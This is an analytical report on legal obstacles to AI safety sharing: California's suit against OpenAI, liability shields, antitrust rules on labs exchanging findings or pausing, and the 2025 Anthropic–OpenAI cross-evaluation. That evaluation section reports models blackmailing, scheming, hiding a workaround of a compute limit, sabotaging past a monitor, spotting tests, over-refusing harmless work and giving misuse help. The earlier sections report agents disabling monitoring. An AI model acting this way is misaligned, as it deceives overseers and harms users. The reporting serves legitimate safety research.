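California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger to the community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

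Much of California's case against OpenAI rests on the company's own disclosures. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

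Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but the 80 were losses of control that OpenAI had counted itself, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. A lab's lawyers could conclude that looking hard for such cases and counting them generously gives a prosecutor a bigger number than hardly looking would. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified.

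But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. The inclusion of outside messages suggests that what a lab writes to others about an incident is among the first evidence investigators obtain.

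Nothing public indicates that any of the evidence came from CAISI or the Forum, so stronger confidentiality for their channels would probably not have prevented the suit. A trial could still make their records public. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened, although a settlement could prevent that. A separate lawsuit could also lead to disclosure. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public-interest law non-profit sued OpenAI in September over the same attack.

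### The case against broad immunity

Labs would have less to fear from sharing if nothing they reported could be used in a lawsuit or an enforcement action. But that protection would hurt people outside the lab. Hugging Face, for example, could lose its claim for damages because the company whose agents attacked it had filed a report. Liability is also one of the few things that make a lab pay for harm to people who are not its customers. With broad immunity, a lab could report a flaw, leave it unfixed and release the model with less to lose.

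The evidence that legal shields greatly increase sharing is weaker than their supporters suggest. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private entities in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. But those figures count what the government sent to companies, while the liability shield is meant to encourage companies to share information. Hospitals' patient-safety privilege is stronger than any protection AI labs have, yet it did not produce a working national system. Pilots do respond to the FAA's waiver, but it is much narrower than full immunity.

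A better approach would protect the report but not the underlying facts. Plaintiffs and regulators could not use the lab's message to CAISI or the Forum as evidence, but they could still demand the lab's logs and question its engineers. The 2002 infrastructure programme already works roughly this way. American evidence rules also generally bar plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove that a defendant was negligent, partly so that fear of a lawsuit does not discourage people from fixing things. The law should treat safety reports similarly, except when a lab reports a serious flaw and then releases the model without dealing with it.

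Labs may find it too little to protect the report but not the underlying records, since a plaintiff who obtains the logs hardly needs the report. Investigators might find it too generous, because a report tells them which logs to ask for. There would be disputes over where the report ends and the underlying records begin, as there have been for hospitals. Even so, this protection would remove the penalty that a lab now risks by writing a candid warning to somebody else, without shielding the lab from the consequences of the flaw.

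The table sets out the protection for the lab's report in December 2026, depending on who holds it.

| Who holds the information | Main shield | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Legal privilege for lawyers' advice; protective orders in court | Plaintiffs, Congress and investigators can demand the underlying records |
| CAISI | FOIA Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act; the 2015 Act for the cyber part | Congress can obtain it; other agencies may receive it; CAISI's own test results have weaker cover |
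| Department of Homeland Security | The 2002 infrastructure programme, or the 2015 Act | The report must concern critical infrastructure or a cyber threat |
| The Forum and its members | Their agreement; FOIA does not apply; the 2015 Act's liability and antitrust protections for cyber indicators | Subpoenas override the agreement; findings about deception or biology probably fall outside the 2015 Act |
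| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53's exemption from public-records requests | The attorney general can use a report against the lab |
| New York officials | The state's general exemption for commercial information | The RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027 |
| UK AISI | Sections 41 and 43 of the Freedom of Information Act, plus the national security exemptions | Public-interest arguments can force release; UK AISI's own results fit section 41 badly |
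| EU AI Office | Article 78 of the AI Act | The Office can use the report in enforcement |

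## When does antitrust law allow rival labs to exchange safety findings?

US antitrust law lets rival labs exchange most technical safety findings, such as a jailbreak or a test result, and almost certainly forbids them to agree on when to release their models. Many useful exchanges fall between these two cases, and labs' lawyers have little official guidance on them. The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 covers warnings about cyber threats, but probably not findings about deception or biological weapons.

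### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read this to mean only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal "per se", meaning whatever the reason. These are agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide up a market. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made the agreement, but not that it harmed competition. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

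Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products, and usually that the companies control enough of the market to cause it. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

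Antitrust law does not count safety as a benefit in its own right. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not overrule that choice. A lab that shares a jailbreak can instead argue that its customers get a better product sooner and that nobody pays to discover the same flaw twice. An agreement to delay model releases has little justification besides safety, which a court following the 1978 ruling would not weigh.

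The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all enforce these rules. But customers and competitors bring most antitrust suits, and they can recover three times their losses. An assurance from the government therefore covers only part of a lab's risk.

### What can go wrong when labs cooperate

Felstead raises four concerns about cooperation between labs: output restrictions, price fixing, market allocation and the sharing of competitively sensitive information.

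Output restrictions matter most for safety, because a pause in development is one. Felstead applies the law to a scheme from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. He sees little antitrust risk if each lab decides on its own to pause, because there is no agreement, and no risk if a law requires the pause. If the labs sign a contract to pause, he sees a considerable risk that a court would call it an output restriction and condemn it without hearing their reasons.

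Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each lab could separately hire the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when any one lab's model failed a test. Felstead doubts that this solves the antitrust problem, since one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work. But he thinks that an independent auditor applying objective tests would give the labs an argument that the rule of reason should apply.

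Price fixing and market allocation are easier to avoid, because labs don't need either to make models safer. Two labs would be fixing prices if they agreed to charge a minimum price for their safest models in order to fund safety research. They would be allocating markets if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers so that neither had to repeat the other's tests.

The fourth concern, the exchange of competitively sensitive information, bears most directly on an intermediary. Sharing future prices, product plans or customer data can help companies coordinate without an agreement. Courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason, but they may also treat them as evidence of a secret agreement. If two labs swapped launch dates in March and both postponed their launches in April, they would struggle to persuade a jury that they had acted independently,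 even if each had a sound safety reason.

### The go-between as a legal device

American courts have considered information intermediaries for more than a century. In the *American Column* case of 1921, hardwood producers sent detailed reports of their sales to a trade association, whose manager circulated them and urged members not to overproduce. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, it allowed another association to circulate average costs and past sales without identifying individual members. Both industries used an intermediary, so the cases differed mainly in what it passed on.

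The government later turned this idea into a formal safe harbour for health care. Hospitals and doctors wanted to compare prices and wages, and in the 1996 version of their health-care policy statements the Justice Department and the FTC said that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey that met these conditions:

- a third party, such as a consultant, a university or a trade association, managed the survey;
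- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 per cent of it;
- nobody could work out any one provider's prices or wages from the results.

The safe harbour applied only to health care, but lawyers in other industries often copied it. Its conditions give an idea of how AI labs might pool failure rates. A study by three labs would have too few contributors. Six labs running 10,000 trials each would pass, because each would contribute about 17 per cent of the data. If one of them ran 20,000, its share would rise to about 29 per cent, which is too high. The three-month rule works for prices, because old prices are less useful for fixing future ones, but it suits failure rates badly, because a warning about a dangerous model loses most of its usefulness in three months.

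Using an intermediary never guaranteed protection from antitrust liability outside those conditions. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit against oil companies that had compared salaries with the help of a consultant. The data were current and detailed, and the companies did not share the results with employees.

The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, argued that data intermediaries can make collusion easier instead of preventing it, and that modern software can extract competitive value from old data. Later cases partly support her argument. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a November 2025 settlement to train its models on rivals' private data only if that data was at least 12 months old,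 four times the age the health-care rule had required. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts have made whether pricing software pools competitors' non-public information central to claims about it.

An AI safety intermediary also exists to pool non-public information. The pricing cases don't make the Forum illegal, since sharing jailbreaks doesn't help labs set subscription prices. But labs can no longer assume that hiring an outsider and removing names will satisfy antitrust enforcers.

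### The guidelines that disappeared in 2024

Until recently, labs could also turn to general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000. These set out "safety zones" for companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, and for joint research that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Felstead thinks neither zone would have helped the frontier labs much, presumably because there are so few of them.

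A more useful part of the guidelines covered competitors that genuinely combined their work. The agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to any side agreement that such a project reasonably needed, even one of a type that is normally illegal per se. Two labs could have cited this to defend a promise not to release a jointly tested model until the tests had finished.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing they were out of date, and told companies to consult the statutes and court rulings instead. Two Republican FTC commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, now chairman, opposed the withdrawal. In 2025 Felstead saw this as a sign that the agencies might write new guidelines, and suggested including a safe harbour for AI safety research. No replacement seems to have appeared by December 2026.

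### What labs can still rely on

The Justice Department and FTC's April 2014 joint policy statement on sharing information about cyberattacks remains the closest official text to what labs need. According to Mondaq, it covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, which the agencies thought unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the sharing properly. It does not cover prices, output, customers or strategic plans. A lab could argue that details of a jailbreak for biological weapons are just as technical and just as useless for fixing prices. This is a good argument, but the agencies have not endorsed it.

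A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about its plans. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intentions. None of the labs had asked for a letter when Felstead wrote, and he suggests they may fear that the department would decline to say, leaving them under scrutiny without an answer.

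The department has set useful precedents. In October 2014 it said it did not intend to challenge a platform, run by the security firm CyberPoint, on which companies would share reports of cyberattacks. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. That July it cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and other drug makers to share information about factories and supplies for antibody treatments, but not about prices. A similar fast track would suit AI safety. The department normally publishes each request with its reply, although companies can ask it to keep sensitive parts confidential. Publication may deter the Forum, whose sharing agreement is secret, but I would count it as a benefit.

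The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers firmer protection because courts must follow it. If competitors sign a contract for a joint research venture, no court can treat the venture itself as illegal per se. If they also notify the agencies within 90 days, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses, not three times that amount. The Act defines a venture broadly enough to include collecting, exchanging and analysing research information. Felstead thinks it would probably cover labs that design red-teaming methods together or exchange benchmarks.

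The Act protects people who make or carry out a contract, so it might not cover researchers at two labs who swap findings by email without one. It also excludes agreements that restrict marketing or divide markets, and exchanges of cost, sales or price information that the research does not require. Felstead concludes that the Act may not cover a pause in development, and proposes amending it to allow time-limited pauses in response to a specific danger.

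Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could give labs more protection. It allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. But the government would have to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to do that.

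Felstead prefers a new statute. He supports the Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would exempt the exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent or investigate frontier model risks. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would protect warnings about deception as well as malware, but a promise to delay a release is hard to describe as "information or assistance".

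### Stricter rules in Europe

European law applies more easily to exchanges of information because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. According to Mayer Brown, the European Commission's acting head of competition said in March 2026 that the Commission could pursue collusion by algorithm without proving a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough.

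The recipient can also be liable, because EU courts presume that a company that receives a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market takes them into account. An engineer who gets an unwanted email about a competitor's release date should therefore object in writing and tell the company's lawyers. In the United States, an unsolicited email that nobody acted on would not amount to an agreement, though the FTC might still object to the sender's conduct.

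In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had used technical discussions to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices. The Commission accepted that they could cooperate on technical questions, but not that they could agree to leave good technology unused. Labs that share a safety filter and then agree not to offer a stronger one would risk a similar case.

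A 2023 EU regulation provides a safe harbour for joint research, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept that using a clean team or an independent trustee can reduce the antitrust risk of exchanging information, so intermediaries have some official recognition in Europe as a legal safeguard.

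### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, wanted the government to mediate talks between labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for an exemption.

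Current and former enforcers mostly saw no need for one. Mondaq collects their positions:

| Who | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | FTC chairman | Regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors |
| Stanley Woodward | Associate attorney general, heading the Justice Department's antitrust work in September | Existing law can accommodate safety cooperation; any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting" |
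| Jonathan Kanter | Former head of the Antitrust Division | Labs don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and the law already permits legitimate safety collaboration |
| Lina Khan | Former FTC chair | Existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products, and AI has no exemption from them |

Kanter and Woodward have the stronger argument on sharing findings, which few enforcers would want to punish. Their answer doesn't help with a joint pause, the case where the labs most need an exemption and enforcers least want to grant one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao go further than any of the four, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

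By 21 September the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety, according to a Bloomberg report that Mondaq cites. Mondaq notes that such guidance would not bind courts in private suits, although they may find it persuasive. In mid-November, most experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but still wanted guidance, business review letters or similar advice from the FTC. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the respondents, so the poll is only a rough guide to expert opinion. A lawyer at Vinson & Elkins took a similar view in Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, which argues that existing routes leave labs more room than the debate suggests.

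The next head of the Antitrust Division may have different priorities. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division.

### The slowdown lawsuit

Without waiting for the agencies, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in federal court in northern California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and argue that an illegal agreement to slow AI development would make their subscriptions less valuable.

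The plaintiffs say that the companies made the agreement largely in public, on the day Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. US law generally protects such joint lobbying anyway.

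The subscribers mainly argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This closely resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning against the engineers in 1978, and it would be hard to answer if the labs did agree to slow down. The case may be weaker on proof of an agreement. Executives who praise a rival's essay have not necessarily promised anything, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not show a conspiracy. The subscribers would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them.

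The case is at an early stage. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the suit and take its part to arbitration (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November the judge refused to let the company separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). I found no ruling on whether the alleged conduct was illegal.

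The suit concerns the pace of development and does not directly threaten the exchange of jailbreaks. But if it reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could ask for messages between the companies and search them for discussion of timing. A safety warning that mentions a launch date would then become evidence.

### Five messages, ranked by risk

A researcher at one lab might email a counterpart at another a transcript of a jailbreak, the failure rate from a pooled study, the training method the lab used to fix the flaw, the planned release date of the repaired model, and a promise to hold that model back if the other lab does the same. The table ranks these five items from least to most risky under US antitrust law. This ranking is a judgement, since no court has ruled on messages like these.

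| Message | Probable treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak transcript | Rule of reason, with very little to weigh against it; the 2015 Act exempts it if it concerns a cyber threat | Details of an unreleased product or of customers |
| Pooled failure rate | Rule of reason; low risk if a third party combines enough labs' results | A breakdown by lab, or an agreement to hide the rate from customers |
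| Safety training recipe | Rule of reason; the 1993 Act can protect a formal research project | A promise to use only this recipe or to stop looking for a better one |
| Planned release date | Rule of reason, but hard to justify and useful as evidence of collusion | A reply giving the other lab's date |
| Promise to delay a release | Probably illegal per se | Very little, since the promise is itself the offence |

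The failure rate raises more concern than the transcript because it indicates product quality. If customers choose models partly for reliability, labs that see each other's rates may feel less pressure to improve. Publishing the pooled rate would reduce this concern, because customers would know as much as the labs.

A recipe for making models safer is the hardest kind of finding to classify under antitrust law. Sharing it could make every lab's model safer, which is a strong defence under the rule of reason. But in 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls so that no company would get ahead. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. The legal risk came from the restrictions they allegedly attached to the research, and labs can avoid it by leaving each other free to develop and sell something better.

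The release date adds almost nothing to the warning, because the finder can tell the other lab that the flaw is urgent without saying when its own model will launch. Instead of promising to delay, the lab could decide on its own to delay. A lab may hold back its own model for as long as it likes and explain why in public, provided it does not make the delay depend on what its rivals do.

An intermediary could pass on the jailbreak and the failure rate, send the recipe through a formal research agreement, and delete the rest of the email. It would have to do this before the other lab reads the email.

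## What happens when two rival labs test each other's models directly?

Two labs can also cross-evaluate, running their safety tests on each other's models without an intermediary. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in June and early July 2025, and each published its findings on 27 August. In 2026 they discussed a binding contract for more tests, but nothing public shows that they signed it.

### The models and the access

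Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each lab used tests it had built and also ran them on its own models for comparison. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can run with or without this step. OpenAI mostly switched it on, and Anthropic switched it off for its largest set of tests.

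All six models were already on sale, and the testers used them through the public API, which lets any paying developer send prompts from a program. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside the model, as developers often do for government testers. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and ChatGPT or the Claude app might behave differently.

The two labs did not have equal access to each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic could not use any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI's own report (2025) quotes long passages of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the version of the API that o3-pro required.

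The labs exchanged results before publishing, to reduce the chance that either would seriously misunderstand the other's models. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, for helping to arrange the exercise, so even this direct exchange had some third-party help.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4. Researchers wrote 250 short instructions for the agent, which played a user and invented documents, tools and emergencies to see what the tested model would do. A second copy of Claude scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, without being told which model had taken part. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on which situations the researchers chose, but they think clear gaps between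 models usually reflect real differences.

The most worrying results involved misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, make methamphetamine and bombs, and plan attacks on sporting events. The agent had given the models a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) that encouraged them to comply, but after that a plain request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but with more resistance. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

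o3's caution led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. In one conversation, o3 refused routine security work, including a request to review a document.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be losing touch with reality. It typically pushed back at first and suggested getting help, then gave in after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3, in one conversation, accepted a cancer patient's belief that her oncologist was poisoning her and gave her detailed advice on collecting evidence.

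Anthropic also placed the models in fictional scenarios where blackmail would serve their goals. In a version adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. These rates can't be compared with those of the other models because the researchers changed the scenario. Bowman and colleagues treat the rates as proof that the behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how misaligned each model is.

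Anthropic concluded that, overall, o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. In the detailed results, however, o4-mini did worse on several measures, including misuse. The findings on o3 also depended on the test. When Anthropic used a different agent, which chose its own line of questioning and investigated each model 50 times, o3 was no better than the Claude models at resisting harmful requests.

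### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI first tested whether models followed the instruction hierarchy, which puts a model's built-in rules ahead of the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. In one test, the developer's instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations designed to make the models break the developer's rules, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and outperformed the other models by a wider margin.

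The jailbreak test put each of 60 forbidden questions into about 20 disguises, for roughly 1,200 prompts. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they blamed most of the gap on their automatic grader. In one prompt, a landlord wanted a polite way to keep babies, frail old people and disabled people out of his flats. Opus 4 ignored the prejudice and listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure. Claude's real weakness was the "past tense" trick, which turns a harmful request into a question about history. When a user asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both Claude models answered, adding that the history was for understanding, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

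A milder test told the models to act as maths tutors and never reveal the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did extremely well, far better than Opus 4 with reasoning. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a blind pupil's needs, but tended to believe users who claimed the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite pattern.

The two companies' models differed most on factual questions, which OpenAI asked without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused to answer 81 per cent and got a quarter of the rest right. OpenAI's models nearly always tried, so they gave more correct answers and many more false ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

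Suppose, with invented figures, that two models face the same 100 questions and each is right half the time when it answers. The cautious model answers 30 questions and gets 15 right, while the bold one answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the cautious model scores 15 − 15*c* and the bold one 50 − 50*c*. The bold model scores higher if *c* is below 1 and lower if *c* is above 1. A trivia player would choose the bold model and a doctor the cautious one, so the labs can't determine from the test which policy is right.

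The last group of tests looked for scheming, in which a model acts against its instructions and lies about it. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 scenarios, and OpenAI ran each model 100 times in every one. OpenAI's o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the companies' models as a whole hardly differed. The average rate for every model was below 25 per cent, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

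The two companies have since replaced all six models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. The scores describe outdated models, so the exercise now matters mainly as a trial of the method.

### What each lab gained

Either lab could have run most of these tests without the other's help. The models were public, and OpenAI has called evaluating rivals' systems standard practice in the industry. The agreement added permission, looser filters and a chance to compare findings before publishing.

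OpenAI learned how its models behave in situations it had not prioritized, such as when a model controlling a city's water supply could leak documents to the press. Otherwise, Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on. That is reassuring about OpenAI's own testing but suggests that the exercise turned up few surprises. In their reports, neither lab attributes a particular fix to the other's tests. OpenAI credits GPT-5's better handling of misuse partly to a new training technique. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 improved on misuse and sycophancy but does not attribute this to OpenAI's results.

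The clearest gains came from running one lab's existing tests on the other lab's models. OpenAI's grader made mistakes on every model, but it made more on Claude models, which often declined by tactfully redirecting the conversation instead of refusing outright. A lab that grades only its own models could easily miss how much its grader depends on one style of refusal.

OpenAI also noticed that o3 usually stated in its written reasoning when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid such words. In one scenario, Opus 4 got around a fixed limit on computing power, and when challenged it reasoned that it should stress technical details "while avoiding any direct acknowledgment" of what it had done. Many researchers hope to catch scheming by monitoring a model's reasoning, but a monitor that works well on o3 might miss the same conduct in Opus 4. A lab with only one of the two models would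 have no way to find this out.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through a text-only set-up designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, often stopping after writing that they would use a tool. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the set-up almost certainly caused these errors.

### Why the scores favour one side

Anthropic's set-up also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini more than the others. In a test of whether a model could carry out sabotage without an AI monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic thinks most of the difference came from how well each model could use Anthropic's tools. A model that fails at sabotage because it can't operate the software is not safer than one that succeeds, but an outsider who saw only the scores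 might think it was.

Tests tuned to one lab's models create a subtler bias. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed attacks that human testers had found by working on particular OpenAI models. Suppose two models each fail against 5 per cent of attacks, and an attack's success on one is independent of its success on the other. Testers try 1,000 attacks on model A and keep the 50 that work. When they replay those 50 on model B, only two or three succeed, so B resists about 95 per cent of them and A resists none, even though the models are equally robust. Real attacks often work on several models, which reduces the bias, but the test still favours the model that the attacks weren't developed on. OpenAI made a similar point about Claude's strong result.

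The same reasoning makes Claude's scheming results look slightly worse. OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, which should have given Claude an advantage, yet the two companies' models scored about the same. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios have the reverse problem, because the researchers designed them around known faults in Claude.

Some models also worked out that they were being tested. In one case, Opus 4 reasoned that a supervisor's odd request might be "a test of decision-making under pressure", and o3 guessed that an impossible coding task was a trap. Neither lab can be sure how those models would have behaved if they hadn't suspected a test.

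Both labs admit these weaknesses and decline to rank the models precisely. Better preparation would remove some of the weaknesses. OpenAI suggested standardized tools for running the tests and named CAISI and UK AISI as bodies well placed to help. Labs that want to test each other well may therefore still need a third party to build the tools.

### Terms of service and the fear of copying

A lab that tests a rival's model is also that rival's customer. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* reports that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", to train competing models or to reverse-engineer the service, unless Anthropic expressly approves.

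In the same summer as the joint tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that such comparisons help improve safety. Its spokeswoman, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, called the decision disappointing, "considering our API remains available to them". Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

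That exception is hard to police. If OpenAI asks Claude 500 questions about self-harm, the answers show OpenAI's engineers both how safely Claude behaves and what a competing product does well. The prompts look the same in Anthropic's logs whichever purpose the engineers have.

The tested lab also worries that its rival will keep the outputs and train on them. If the figures for Anthropic's main test apply to each model, its agent collected about 26,000 replies from each. Many were responses to strange invented emergencies, which would make poor training data for a commercial product but would help a lab copy how a rival's model handles dangerous requests. The testing lab also faces a risk, because its questions pass through the tested lab's computers, and engineers there could train the next model on them and spoil the test. A promise by both sides not to keep the other's data would address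 both problems, though neither company could easily check that the other had kept it.

### The agreement discussed in 2026

In August 2025 Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher on the project, said they wanted more joint tests, covering more subjects and future models, according to TechBriefly (2025). They also hoped other labs would join. In its own report, however, Anthropic expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its safety testing, because it takes a lot of organizing and requires expertise in unfamiliar models.

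The two companies have since discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (21 September 2026), which placed the talks before the summer's run of cybersecurity incidents. The fullest public summary, *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, attributes the story to one person with knowledge of the talks, which took place earlier in the year and involved both companies' lawyers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. The Information could not establish whether they had concluded the agreement, and neither company commented.

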